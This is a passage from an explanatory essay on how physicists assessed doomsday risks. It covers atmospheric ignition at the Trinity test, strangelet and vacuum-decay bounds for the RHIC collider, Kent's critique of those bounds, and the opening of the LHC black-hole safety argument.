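| 1975 | Dudley | The probability of ignition, slightly less than 3 in 1,000,000 |
| 2015 | Horgan | Odds that Compton calculated, slightly less than 1 in 3,000,000 |

The last version makes the risk nine times smaller, apparently by mistake. It also appears in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023). In both versions, Compton also approves the test based on the odds, which goes beyond what Buck wrote.

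Bethe answered Dudley in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1976. He denied that there had ever been such a probability and wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. He agreed with Dudley that there must not be a nuclear war, but saw no need to add a false reason to the many good ones. In a second letter, Dudley accepted some of the criticisms and raised a different danger, that hydrogen nuclei in the ocean might fuse with each other. The editor then closed the correspondence, adding on Bethe's behalf that ordinary hydrogen, unlike deuterium, needs temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun to fuse.

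Bethe was almost certainly right about the physics, but his explanation of the figure is less convincing. In 1991 he said that Compton had never seen his calculations, or Konopinski's better ones, so the worry was "still spooking in his mind". If so, Buck may have understood Compton and reported his fear accurately. But Compton was the leading expert on how radiation scatters, and the 1946 report used his prediction of the energy that hot air radiates away. It would be odd if nobody had shown him the result. Bethe was also guessing about events he had not followed closely. He dated Compton's interview to 1947 or 1948, more than a decade too early.

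### Fermi's bets and his ten per cent

Several people confirm that there were jokes about ignition at the test site. Conant wrote that someone had joked about it a few minutes before the explosion. Bethe remembered Fermi offering a bet to relieve the tension, and thought that a few people took it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was displeased at first. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021), a history written at Los Alamos, he later decided that Fermi's talk had helped to calm people's nerves.

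The bets don't show how likely Fermi thought ignition was, since no one could have collected on a bet that the world would end. The physicists also ran a dollar-a-head betting pool on the power of the bomb, which is better evidence of what they believed. Science Musings (1992), which follows the historian Richard Rhodes, lists some of the entries: Teller chose 45,000 tons of TNT, Bethe 8,000 and Oppenheimer 300. The official figure today is 21,000. Senior people in the project therefore disagreed by a factor of 150, but on the 1946 figures even Teller's guess was several hundred thousand times smaller than what ignition would have required.

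The story that Fermi put the odds of ignition at 10 per cent has a weaker basis. Future and Cosmos (2018), a blog, takes it from *The Doomsday Machine*, a 2017 book in which Daniel Ellsberg, a former defence analyst, was quoting someone else. In that version, Fermi says that igniting the atmosphere would be a miracle and reckons "the chance of a miracle to be about ten percent". Matheny repeated the figure with the qualifier "by one account" but left out the remark about a miracle. A text by Salisbury CND (2025), a local branch of the British Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, omits both the remark and the qualifier, and says that Fermi "privately" put the chances of global ruin at about 10 per cent.

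Fermi's remark gives a probability of 10 per cent if taken literally, but people don't call something a miracle if they expect it one time in ten. It also sounds like a joke, since Fermi was taking bets at the time. Bethe said that Fermi did not believe ignition was possible. We would need a note from the time, or a second witness, to treat the figure as Fermi's considered estimate.

Ellsberg's broader case doesn't depend on the joke. As a reader summarises it in a comment on Restricted Data, the theorists had reduced the odds to three in a million on paper, but the experimentalists knew that an error or a major omission in the calculation could make the true odds significantly higher. The three-in-a-million figure is no better supported here than in Buck's article, but the point about errors is sound without it. In a comment that Horgan printed in 2023, Wellerstein does not accept all of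 Ellsberg's argument but thinks Ellsberg shows that physicists in 1945 could not dismiss the idea as easily as Bethe later did.

### How sure Bethe and Teller were

Bethe's descriptions of the danger became more dismissive over the years:

- Soon after the war he told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that igniting the air or sea "seems extremely unlikely", as Time magazine reported.
- In March 1946 he wrote in the *Bulletin* that public concern was "very well taken" but that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins".
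- In 1976 he called ignition simply impossible.
- In a 1982 interview he said he hadn't believed in it "from the first minute", and that in Oppenheimer's place he would not have bothered to visit Compton.
- In 1991 he called it "absolute nonsense".

Bethe's opinion may not have changed much, because the margins he calculated were huge from the start. But his audience had changed, and Wellerstein suspects that after the exchange with Dudley, Bethe was sick of the subject and played down both the effort made in 1945 and the concerns that remained. Bethe's 1946 article is the better guide to what a well-informed physicist could say near the time. In it, he acknowledged that some scientists might see a remote chance that their theories were false at some point, and he called a detailed study "absolutely essential" before any test of an improved bomb.

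Teller's statements varied more. In the October 1945 letter he told Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air. Ten months later he put his name to a report that left open a distant possibility. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, he asked the physicist Gregory Breit and his group to rework the problem from first principles. According to Wellerstein, they found some better ways to handle it and reached essentially the same conclusion.

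Teller's letter is therefore good evidence that he thought the Trinity conclusions involved a long extrapolation, but it doesn't reliably show how large he had thought the risk was. Nobody measured nitrogen fusion between July and October 1945, so new measurements can't have shortened the extrapolations. The physicists had, however, seen three explosions, which showed them roughly how a real fireball behaves. Wellerstein also suspects that Teller overstated the earlier doubts to make his present confidence look better founded.

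### Bridgman's protest before Crossroads

Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who studied matter at high pressure, objected to the next round of tests, the Crossroads series, which was to include an underwater explosion. In early 1946 he wrote to Bethe that the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he objected to the form of the argument. He thought nobody has enough imagination to foresee what happens "when we push far into new territory", so the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to him.

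According to Restricted Data, Bridgman worried less about the world ending than about the public later discovering how thin the evidence had been. He warned that a reaction against science might suppress "all scientific freedom". Norris Bradbury, who by then directed Los Alamos, forwarded Bridgman's letter to Groves on 13 March 1946. Wellerstein found no sign that it changed the plans.

Bethe's article appeared two days later and mentions letters from many scientists, possibly including Bridgman's. It contains a direct answer to Bridgman, in which Bethe denied that a bomb test pushed nuclear physics into new territory. He argued that nuclei in the heated air or water would collide at lower energies than laboratories normally used, and that physicists could extrapolate down to those energies with a theory that experiments had always confirmed. He saw the greatest danger in a resonance, an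 energy at which two nuclei react far more readily than at nearby energies. Even with the strongest possible resonance, he wrote, the result fell short of a chain reaction by many powers of ten.

This is a good reply for the bombs of 1946, but it doesn't cover the much higher temperatures that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered five months later. It also doesn't answer Bridgman's complaint that outsiders could not see the evidence, since the detailed calculations were secret. Wellerstein wonders whether the protest led the three to write up their report. If so, they finished it about three weeks too late for the underwater test that had worried Bridgman.

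### Who gave the order, and who knew

The laboratory's leaders thought a test essential because the implosion design was new and complicated. Kenneth Bainbridge, the Harvard physicist who directed the test, added that if the first bomb failed over enemy territory, the enemy might recover its plutonium. Carr reports that Groves ordered the test for 16 July because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether the United States had a working weapon.

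The test's senior leaders had planned to fire at four in the morning, but it was raining, and rain would have brought concentrated fallout down on the surrounding area. At about 4:45 Bainbridge received a forecast that the weather at 5:30 would be "possible but not ideal", and they decided to fire then. Bainbridge unlocked the master switches. Donald Hornig, a young chemist, stood at a switch that could still have stopped the countdown.

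The final decision depended on weather, fallout and the date of the Potsdam conference. Six days before the test, according to the National Security Archive, Oppenheimer approved a written recommendation to evacuate local people if their total exposure reached 60 to 100 roentgens. An Army detachment of 144 soldiers stood by with 140 vehicles. Carr describes these preparations at length but mentions no comparable limit or approval for the risk of igniting the atmosphere. In his account, Bethe and Konopinski had already shown that ignition could not happen. It seems that the theorists settled the matter among themselves and no one reopened it before the test.

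Groves knew about the worry over ignition because he had heard Fermi joking about it. Salisbury CND, citing Ellsberg, also reports that Groves drafted a press release in case the explosion killed Oppenheimer and the other observers. This shows he was prepared for a much stronger explosion than expected, but the release can't have been a precaution against ignition, because ignition would have killed everyone.

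Conant, a civilian who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, reportedly wrote the day after the test that the length of the flash had made him briefly fear the atmosphere had ignited. His account is the closest thing there is to testimony from the day itself. He described ignition as "once discussed as a possibility", so at least one civilian near the top of the project knew about the idea. A surprisingly long flash was enough to shake his confidence in the theorists' answer.

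It is unclear whether anyone told the President or the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. Future and Cosmos claims that there is no record of scientists ever informing a president, and the comment on Restricted Data attributes a similar finding about civilian authorities generally to Ellsberg. That finding is too strong if it includes Conant, but it may well be correct for Truman and Stimson, although a missing record can't rule out a conversation. The copy of Teller's October 1945 letter that Wellerstein cites comes from the files of the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on atomic policy. The subject therefore reached papers close to the Secretary of War, but only after the test and in connection with a different bomb.

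In Germany the question did reach the head of government, if the armaments minister Albert Speer is to be believed. In his 1970 memoir, Speer recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction might get out of control and continue indefinitely. Heisenberg gave him no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star. The reader on Restricted Data concludes that Hitler turned down the bomb for this reason. Ball disagrees, arguing that the German scientists doubted they could deliver a bomb in time to affect the war, and that the money went to rockets.

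## Cosmic rays as evidence that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider was safe

The physicists who cleared the Trinity test relied almost entirely on theory. By 1999, the physicists reviewing RHIC could add evidence from nature, because cosmic rays have been smashing heavy nuclei together for billions of years with no visible disaster. Theoretical uncertainty remained, because every count of those collisions depends on assumptions about which ones resemble the collider's. Most of the technical argument over RHIC was about those assumptions.

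### The three feared events

Two gold nuclei colliding at RHIC carried a total of about 40 trillion electronvolts (TeV), more than any earlier accelerator had put into one collision. Jaffe and colleagues thought this total was misleading, because what matters is how much energy goes into a tiny volume. A bat hitting a baseball involves far more energy but doesn't threaten the planet. At RHIC, 394 protons and neutrons shared the 40 TeV, and accelerators at Fermilab in Illinois and at CERN had already collided individual elementary particles at higher energies than RHIC would. RHIC was new in that it brought hundreds of quarks together at once and heated a larger region.

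Worries about black holes and vacuum decay therefore come up with any new machine. Jaffe and colleagues dealt with black holes quickly, estimating that gravity in a RHIC collision would be about 10⁻²² times as strong as the nuclear force, far too weak to pull the debris together.

Vacuum decay was harder to rule out. Physicists think that empty space has a structure and can exist in more than one state, roughly as water can be liquid or ice. Its current state might be only metastable, meaning that it lasts a long time unless a violent enough disturbance tips it into another. Theory suggested that this would take much more concentrated energy than RHIC could supply, but Jaffe and colleagues admitted that theory alone could not give a compelling limit. They relied instead on Hut and Rees's count of 10⁴⁷ natural collisions, which gives the bound of 2×10⁻³⁶.

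This argument has a large safety margin. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron among cosmic rays, so collisions between two of them are about ten billion times rarer. Even if only those collisions could trigger the decay, there would still have been about 10³⁷ of them, giving a bound of 2×10⁻²⁶. The speed of the debris from a natural collision doesn't matter either, because the decay would start where the nuclei met and spread from there. The main remaining doubt is the selection effect.

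The strangelet worry is specific to heavy nuclei, because a strangelet needs many quarks in one place. It reached the public through Scientific American, which in July 1999 printed Wilczek's reply to a reader's letter about black holes at Brookhaven. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, suspected that this reply had set off the alarm, because it compared strangelets to ice-nine, a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. Wilczek had also called the production of a strangelet at RHIC "a speculative but quite respectable possibility". Marburger then chose him as one of the four reviewers. The four agreed that a stable, negatively charged strangelet would be extremely dangerous if RHIC could make one, and gave this scenario most of their attention.

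### What a strangelet disaster would require

Protons and neutrons are made of up and down quarks. Strange quarks are heavier and normally decay almost at once. Two identical quarks cannot occupy the same state, so quarks squeezed tightly together have to take up higher energies. If some of them turn into strange quarks, those can occupy low-energy states that are still empty. Under enough pressure, perhaps in the core of a neutron star, this can save more energy than the extra mass requires.

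In 1984 Edward Witten suggested that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei even without external pressure. The existence of ordinary nuclei doesn't rule this out, because a nucleus would have to convert many of its quarks at once to become strange matter, and converting only one or a few raises its energy.

For a collider to cause a disaster in this way, Jaffe and colleagues wrote, four conditions would all have to hold:

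- Strange matter must be stable in bulk without outside pressure. Astronomers had found no sign of it, and rough calculations made it unlikely without excluding it.
- Very small lumps must also last long enough to do harm, because only very small ones could come out of a collision. A small lump has a large surface for its size, which weakens it, as it weakens light nuclei. Lumps with fewer than 10 to 30 protons' worth of quarks looked especially unlikely to be stable.
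- The stable lumps must have a negative charge. Equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks would make a neutral lump. Strange quarks should be slightly outnumbered because they are heavier, and that makes the lump positive. Stronger forces between the quarks could tip the charge to negative, but the same forces would tend to push the lump apart.
- The collision must be able to make a strangelet. Strangelets are cold objects held together by tens of MeV, whereas the collision reaches temperatures of 100 MeV or more.

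A strangelet's charge matters because a positive one would repel other nuclei, pick up some electrons, and stay in the wall of the machine as an unusual atom. A negative one would attract a nucleus and absorb part of it, which would make the strangelet briefly positive. It would then capture electrons until it was negative again and attract the next nucleus. Jaffe and colleagues knew of nothing that would stop this growth. Dar and colleagues calculated that a strangelet weighing about 0.3 billionths of a gram would be heavy enough to sink to the centre of the Earth, and that the planet might become a lump about 100 metres in radius.

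The reviewers trusted theory about quarks only when it left a safety margin of many powers of ten. Theory left such a margin for strangelet production, although its size depended on the model. In one model, clumps build up piece by piece. Each added proton or neutron makes the clump about 50 times rarer, and each added strange quark makes it a further 5 times rarer. For a strangelet with 60 quarks (as many as 20 protons), 16 of them strange, and a charge of +2, this model predicts roughly one in 10⁴³ collisions. Another model, which treats the debris as a gas with a single temperature, predicts one in 2×10²⁷ at the AGS, Brookhaven's older and less energetic accelerator.

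The two models' estimates differ by a factor of 5×10¹⁵, which suggests that the process was poorly understood. But even on the higher estimate, the expected number of strangelets from RHIC's planned collisions is about 10⁻¹⁶. Both models predict that strangelets become rarer at higher energies, and a negatively charged one would be harder to make because it needs more strange quarks.

One proposed mechanism would have made strange matter more likely to form at RHIC. If the collision produced a hot soup of quarks that cooled by evaporating particles from its surface, the evaporation might carry off strange antiquarks and leave strange quarks behind. The soup would have to contain many more quarks than antiquarks, which physicists did not expect at RHIC. Data from CERN also indicated that the debris cools by expanding rapidly rather than by evaporating. The reviewers considered the mechanism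 very unlikely to work, though this is one of the less certain parts of the theoretical case for safety.

Experimenters had searched ordinary matter for strangelets by looking for abnormally heavy atoms, such as a "nitrogen" atom weighing 100 units instead of 14, and found none. They had also searched the debris of heavy-ion collisions at the AGS and at CERN. The AGS experiments showed that fewer than about one collision in 10⁹ produced a strangelet. That limit is much too weak to rule out strangelets at RHIC, since it would still allow about 200 in the 2×10¹¹ collisions planned there. Only cosmic rays had produced enough collisions to set a stronger limit.

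### Counting collisions on the Moon

The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays hit its rock directly, and the rock contains iron. On Earth they mostly hit the light nuclei of the air, and those collisions are unlikely to make strange matter. Jaffe and colleagues assumed that iron makes up about 1.2 per cent of the Moon's atoms, a low figure from the six Apollo landing sites. They calculated that iron nuclei with at least the AGS's energy strike iron on the Moon about 6×10¹⁰ times a second. Over five billion years this comes to 10²⁸ collisions, or 5×10¹⁶ times as many as RHIC would make.

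A strangelet made on the Moon is more likely to break up before it comes to rest than one made at RHIC, because it moves faster. The reviewers allowed for this by dividing the number of lunar collisions by a million, which leaves 10²² effective collisions. Since the Moon has survived them, the probability that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet is at most about one in 10²². Multiplying by the 2×10¹¹ collisions expected over RHIC's planned lifetime gives an upper bound of 2×10⁻¹¹.

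The same steps give the weaker lunar bounds. "Gold" here means any nucleus with more than 70 protons.

| Collisions counted | Number on the Moon | After dividing by a million | Bound on the risk at RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy or above | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2×10⁻¹¹ |
| "Gold" on iron, AGS energy or above | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2×10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy or above | 2×10²² | 2×10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
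| "Gold" on iron, RHIC energy or above | 2×10¹⁷ | 2×10¹¹ | 1 |

In the bottom row, the Moon has had only as many effective collisions as RHIC was going to make, so its survival is not useful evidence that RHIC was safe. Even that row overstates the similarity, because RHIC collided gold with gold and the Moon contains very little gold. For the "gold" rows, the reviewers extrapolated from lower energies, because nobody had directly measured cosmic-ray nuclei this heavy at the energies needed to imitate RHIC.

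They took the top row most seriously because they thought strangelets were more likely to form at low energies and considered iron a reasonable heavy nucleus. Both opinions come from the theory of strangelet production. Anyone who wants the Moon's survival to count as evidence independent of that theory has to use the lower rows, where the bound is weak or missing.

### Fast debris on the Moon, slow debris in the collider

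An object made in the middle of a RHIC collision can be almost at rest, but the same object made in the middle of an equivalent cosmic-ray collision on the Moon would move through the rock at about 99.995 per cent of the speed of light.

Dar and colleagues explained why that could matter. About 7 MeV binds each proton or neutron in a nucleus, and a strangelet's binding can't be much stronger. An object held together this weakly has a fair chance of surviving a collision with another nucleus if it is moving slower than about a tenth of the speed of light. A much faster one would shatter, probably into harmless pieces, before it could stop and start absorbing matter.

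Jaffe and colleagues wrote a formula for this. For a strangelet with 20 protons' worth of quarks and a charge of −1, the probability of stopping in lunar soil without breaking up is

exp[−350 × (γ − 1)]

where γ is the Lorentz factor from relativity, which equals 1 at rest and grows with speed. At 10 per cent of the speed of light, the strangelet has about a one in six chance of surviving. At 30 per cent, the chance is about one in 20 million. At the speed of the middle of the collision, where γ is about 100, it is zero for any practical purpose.

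The Moon's survival is therefore evidence only if some strangelets would move slowly relative to the Moon. The reviewers thought some would, because they expected strangelets to form mainly among the fragments of the two original nuclei, where protons and neutrons are plentiful, and the fragments of the lunar nucleus barely move. They didn't know how many strangelets would be slow enough, so they tried several versions of a formula for the spread of speeds. In the least favourable version, strangelets on the Moon survived about three millionths as often as those at RHIC. The reviewers rounded this down to one in a million.

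Dar and colleagues made a more pessimistic assumption, that strangelets form only in the middle of the collision. In that case, practically none made on the Moon would survive, while those made at RHIC would have a fair chance of surviving. They agreed that physicists expected otherwise, but they adopted the assumption so that their bound would not depend on that expectation.

The same assumption weakens the reassurance from NA50, a CERN experiment that had already recorded as many collisions between lead nuclei as RHIC would produce between gold nuclei in 100 years. Lead nuclei are about as heavy as gold nuclei, but NA50 fired its beam at a fixed target, so the center of mass of each collision also moved at close to the speed of light. The collisions had less than a tenth of the energy of RHIC's, too.

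### Collisions in space and the rate of exploding stars

To get around this problem, Dar and colleagues considered a natural version of a collider, the occasional collisions between cosmic rays in space. If two cosmic rays have nearly equal energies and meet nearly head on, a strangelet produced in the middle of the collision would be slow relative to the surrounding gas. It would come to rest over a few million years and might later end up in a new star. It would then convert the star to strange matter, releasing about 100 times the energy that a supernova releases as light and motion.

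Their calculation goes as follows, with p as the probability that one RHIC collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet.

- They counted only collisions between nuclei as heavy as lead, at RHIC's energy or above, in which the middle of the collision moved at less than a tenth of the speed of light.
- The gas that forms a star like the Sun fills about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres. Over ten billion years, about 10¹⁶ of these collisions would have happened in it, so an average star would contain about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets.
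- A typical galaxy has about 2.5×10¹⁰ stars. If strangelets had been destroying them over ten billion years, about 2.5×10¹⁶ × p stars would explode each year.
- Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Dar and colleagues argued that strangelets could not account for an extra 2.5 per thousand years without upsetting what astronomers know about supernovae.

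Setting 2.5×10¹⁶ × p below 0.0025 per year gives p < 10⁻¹⁹, which yields the bound of 2×10⁻⁸ for RHIC's ten years. The gas of a single star has undergone about 50,000 times as many comparable collisions as RHIC was going to produce, and astronomers can look for the consequences in billions of stars per galaxy. People on Earth would survive the explosions of these distant stars and could observe them, so the selection effect weakens this bound less than the one on vacuum decay.

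A star might also turn into strange matter much more slowly than a supernova explodes. Such stars would glow, and Dar and colleagues required that their combined light not exceed that of all the normal stars in a galaxy, which gave the same bound. In their most pessimistic variant, a star converts 100 times more slowly than the Earth would, and the bound weakens to 2×10⁻⁶. This allows for a slow catastrophe in which a strangelet takes billions of years to consume the Earth.

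Jaffe and colleagues thought these assumptions were much too harsh. They calculated that the supernova bound would be closer to 10⁻²¹ if iron nuclei at AGS energies were sufficient.

### Kent's objections to the bounds

Kent (2000) played devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. He wrote that scientists normally ignore a scenario that depends on two or three hypotheses with a one per cent chance each, and that this habit is unsafe when the scenario is the end of the world. He asked whether the bounds justified the confidence that their small size suggested, but he did not dispute the theoretical arguments.

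Because the bounds also rely on theory, anyone who claims that the risk is below 2×10⁻⁸ must think the chance of error in each assumption behind the number is about that small. Those assumptions concern a kind of matter that nobody has seen, and neither group tried to say how confident it was in them.

For the Moon, he identified several ways in which the bound could fail:

- Iron may not behave like gold.
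- The assumed spread of strangelet speeds may be wrong, or right in form with a parameter outside the range that the reviewers tried.
- The formula for surviving the slowdown may be wrong, since it assumes that strangelets break up equally easily at all energies.

The first of these matters most. The reviewers had suggested that only a "bizarre" spread of speeds would eliminate the lunar bounds. Kent replied that the bounds disappear even if the reviewers' formula for the speeds is correct, provided that only collisions between gold nuclei make dangerous strangelets in significant numbers.

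For the exploding stars, Kent thought the weakest assumption was that strangelets moving at up to a tenth of the speed of light survive being hit. The bound on p depends on the cube of that speed. If strangelets broke up at anything above one hundredth of the speed of light, the bound would be 1,000 times weaker, or 2×10⁻⁵. A strangelet in space also has to last until a star forms around it, and he gave three reasons why it might not:

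- It might be metastable. A strangelet that decayed after, say, one second could destroy the Earth from inside the collider building, but almost none made in space would reach a star.
- It might turn into something harmless when it absorbs hydrogen, which makes up most interstellar gas, and grow only when it absorbs heavier nuclei such as those on Earth.
- Each time it absorbed a nucleus and threw off debris, the recoil might speed it up again, until a later collision broke it.

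The metastable strangelet is the most serious of these possibilities, and others had raised it with the reviewers privately. Jaffe and colleagues accepted the point in their revision. They estimated that the strangelets RHIC was most likely to make would decay in much less than 10⁻⁷ seconds, too quickly to do harm, but they could not exclude a longer life. The Moon's survival is still evidence of safety in this case, because a strangelet at rest in lunar rock would have as much time to react as one at RHIC. The arguments from the Moon and the stars therefore fail under different assumptions. Both would fail only if a dangerous strangelet decayed within a few million years and also came only from gold nuclei, or only from the middle of the collision.

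How worrying this combination is depends on whether the two properties are independent and how odd each one is. The reviewers called the middle-only spread of speeds bizarre and a suitable lifetime "highly contrived". They said less about the possibility that gold and iron differ. Such a difference wouldn't break any law of physics, but their own production models gave no reason to expect one large enough to matter. Together, the evidence from the stars and the Moon seems to make a disaster less likely than theory alone would, though nobody can say by what factor.

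Kent also questioned whether a positive strangelet was harmless outside solid matter, where electrical repulsion would keep other nuclei away from it. Jaffe and colleagues had calculated that a strangelet with a charge of +6 at room temperature would essentially never fuse with hydrogen. But Kent argued that gravitational pressure inside the Sun would overwhelm the repulsion and the strangelet might grow. It would reach the Sun only through human activity, for example if engineers reused contaminated detector parts in a spacecraft that ended up there. Kent considered this risk small and asked only that the material be handled carefully. The supernova argument also covers positive strangelets, but the lunar argument doesn't, because a positive strangelet would leave the Moon intact.

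### How the reviewers changed their claims

Jaffe and colleagues released the first version of their review in October 1999 and a substantially different one in May 2000, shortly before RHIC's first collisions. Kent raised objections between the two versions and later described what had changed.

The first version of the review described the cosmic-ray evidence as "ample reassurance", but judged it by an odd standard. The reviewers calculated that RHIC could expect to make one dangerous strangelet if p, the chance of making one in a single collision, were 5×10⁻¹². For iron collisions at RHIC's energy, the evidence limited p to about 10,000 times less than that, which they called "a comfortable margin of error".

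But if RHIC were expected to produce one dangerous strangelet, the probability of producing at least one would be about 63 per cent. Reducing that by a factor of 10,000 still leaves a risk of up to about one in 10,000 of destroying the Earth. Kent suspected that the reviewers were confused when they wrote the sentence, because nobody would knowingly offer such a figure to reassure the public.

Dar and colleagues made a similar slip when they wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". If p were as high as their bound allowed, the collider might be expected to produce one dangerous strangelet in that time, and would more likely than not have destroyed the Earth.

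| | First version, October 1999 | Revised version, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar bounds, apart from the case with no useful limit | 2×10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴ (implied) | 2×10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ |
| What counts as safe | "Comfortable margin of error" | No attempt to decide on an acceptable limit |
| Worst-case assumptions | Stars still "decisively rule out" a disaster | No fully satisfactory limit from observation alone |
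| Main support | Theory and cosmic rays, each presented as sufficient | Theory, with cosmic rays as a supplement |

The numbers improved by a factor of ten between the versions because the reviewers refined their estimate of how many strangelets would survive the slowdown. More significantly, the reviewers now stressed that the empirical analyses were not central to the argument for safety. The abstract of the revised review still called the Moon's survival "powerful empirical evidence", given minimal physical assumptions, so someone who read only the abstract would hardly have noticed this change.

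Kent accepted the revision as an adequate scientific response but objected to how the laboratory had used the first version. He understood that the US government had partly relied on the original arguments when it authorised RHIC, and he knew of no effort by Brookhaven to renew the authorisation or tell the press about the new case. He noted that in April 2003 the laboratory's website still sent readers to the unrevised text. This does not make the collider more dangerous, but it means the public had been offered an argument that the reviewers no longer held in the same form.

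### What the collider's run added

Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026) describes the collider's last collisions, between oxygen nuclei, on 6 February 2026. The local radio station WSHU (2026) reports more than 300 trillion collisions since 2000. That total includes every kind of collision, so it can't be compared with the 2×10¹¹ gold collisions in the safety review.

RHIC very probably exceeded the planned number of gold collisions too. Physicists measure a collider's collision rate by its luminosity, and the 1999 calculations assumed 2×10²⁶ cm⁻² s⁻¹. The average in the 2010 run at full energy was 20×10²⁶, ten times the design value, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider Run-10*. The 2014 run produced more gold collisions than all the earlier runs combined, according to the laboratory's *RHIC Run 14* (2014).

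This matters because the bounds grow in proportion to the number of collisions. If RHIC made ten times as many as planned, the lunar bound would rise from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ and the supernova bound from 2×10⁻⁸ to 2×10⁻⁷. A factor of ten barely affects the theoretical case, but a case that relied on the bounds alone would have needed reassessment each time the machine improved.

RHIC has run for a quarter of a century without a catastrophe, and nobody has found a strangelet there or anywhere else. We would expect the same safe record whether the risk had been zero or one in 10,000. The record also can't rule out the very slow destruction that Dar and colleagues considered, in which a strangelet takes millions of years to consume the planet.

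Dar and colleagues had also considered the LHC, which was to collide lead nuclei at about 30 times RHIC's energy. Natural collisions become rarer as the energy rises, so if only collisions at the LHC's energy count, the safety margin is about 50,000 times smaller. Over the same ten-year period, this raises the bound from 2×10⁻⁸ to about one in 1,000. They advised improving the limits or relying more heavily on the theory of heavy-ion collisions. Substituting iron for lead would lower the bound by a factor of about 10¹¹, but Kent had questioned that substitution.

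## Old stars as evidence that the Large Hadron Collider was safe

Jaffe and colleagues dismissed black holes at RHIC because gravity between colliding particles is so weak. They assumed that gravity behaves in the usual way down to the shortest distances, but by 1999 theorists had begun to propose that it might not. In these theories, space has more than three dimensions, and gravity spreads into the extra ones while the other forces do not. Gravity is then weak at long distances but becomes very strong at distances smaller than the extra dimensions, so two particles colliding with a few TeV of energy might form a microscopic black hole.

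According to *Astrophysical Production of Microscopic Black Holes in a Low Planck-scale World*, papers from 2001 and 2002 showed that colliders could make black holes if gravity becomes strong at about 1 TeV. The paper finds that astronomical data had not ruled this out. In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, Plaga (2008) cites a prediction that the LHC could make up to about one black hole per second at full intensity.

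RHIC was still safe from this danger, because each pair of protons or neutrons collided there with only about 0.2 TeV of energy. But the 1999 reasoning no longer covered the LHC, which CERN designed to collide protons at 14 TeV. New theories had made one premise of that reasoning doubtful, although nobody had found a mistake in the arithmetic.

According to *Probing the Improbable* (2008), the theorists who wrote these papers did not consider black holes a hazard, mainly because they assumed the holes would evaporate at once. Two of them suggested using colliders to test whether black holes evaporate. Critics, some of whom later sued to stop the LHC, then asked whether its safety could depend on an effect that physicists still hoped to test.

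### Why the reviewers did not rely on Hawking radiation alone

In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes radiate and so lose mass. In quantum theory, pairs of particles constantly appear and vanish in empty space. Near the edge of a black hole, one of a pair can fall in while the other escapes, carrying away some of the black hole's energy. Small black holes are hotter than large ones and evaporate faster. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, estimated that one made at the LHC would last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Light travels less than a thousandth of the width of a proton in that time, so the black hole would evaporate before it could grow.

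Ellis and colleagues acknowledged that no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect Hawking radiation directly. Hawking's derivation also uses waves of such high frequency that physicists don't trust their theories to describe them. Other derivations avoid these waves and give the same result. Models of fluids in which sound cannot escape from a certain region, much as light cannot escape from a black hole, also give the same result. In a 2007 abstract, the physicist William Unruh called Hawking's derivation "nonsense" but the effect "almost certainly right".

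The same conclusion follows from a more general argument that doesn't depend on Hawking's calculation. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conserved quantity, such as electric charge, prevents it. A black hole made from two quarks has only the conserved quantities of those quarks, so it can turn back into ordinary particles. Its decay rate would also be tied to its production rate, so black holes easy enough to make at the LHC should decay quickly.

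Giddings and Mangano found these arguments very strong but wanted an independent check, because people would be making the black holes on Earth. Most of their paper assumes that black holes never evaporate, so someone who doubts Hawking radiation can still accept the rest of the argument.

### Why only neutral black holes matter

Most black holes made from quarks would start with an electric charge. A fast charged object loses energy to the atoms it passes, whatever it is made of. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop charged black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop those well above 100 TeV. If the LHC could make such black holes, cosmic rays would already have left billions of them in the Earth and the Sun, and neither has been destroyed.

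A dangerous black hole would therefore have to be neutral. It could lose its charge through the Schwinger mechanism, in which the strong electric field around it pulls pairs of particles out of empty space. This process depends on quantum principles very similar to those behind Hawking radiation, but a disaster would require black holes to lose their charge without evaporating. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which this happens, but they couldn't strictly exclude it, so they went on to consider black holes that are both stable and neutral.

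The simple cosmic-ray argument fails for neutral black holes, which interact with matter only through gravity. One made by a cosmic ray would be moving at nearly the speed of light, and slowing it down would take roughly 3 million kilometres of rock as dense as the Earth. The Earth is only about 12,700 kilometres across, and the Sun is not thick enough either. The head-on collisions in space that Dar and colleagues used in their argument about strangelets don't help, because neutral black holes made there would fly out of the galaxy without ending up in a star.

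The LHC's beams meet head on, so any black holes it made would be slower than those made by cosmic rays. Most would still exceed 11 kilometres per second, the speed needed to escape from the Earth, but a few might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano assumed that some would.

### How fast a black hole would grow inside the Earth

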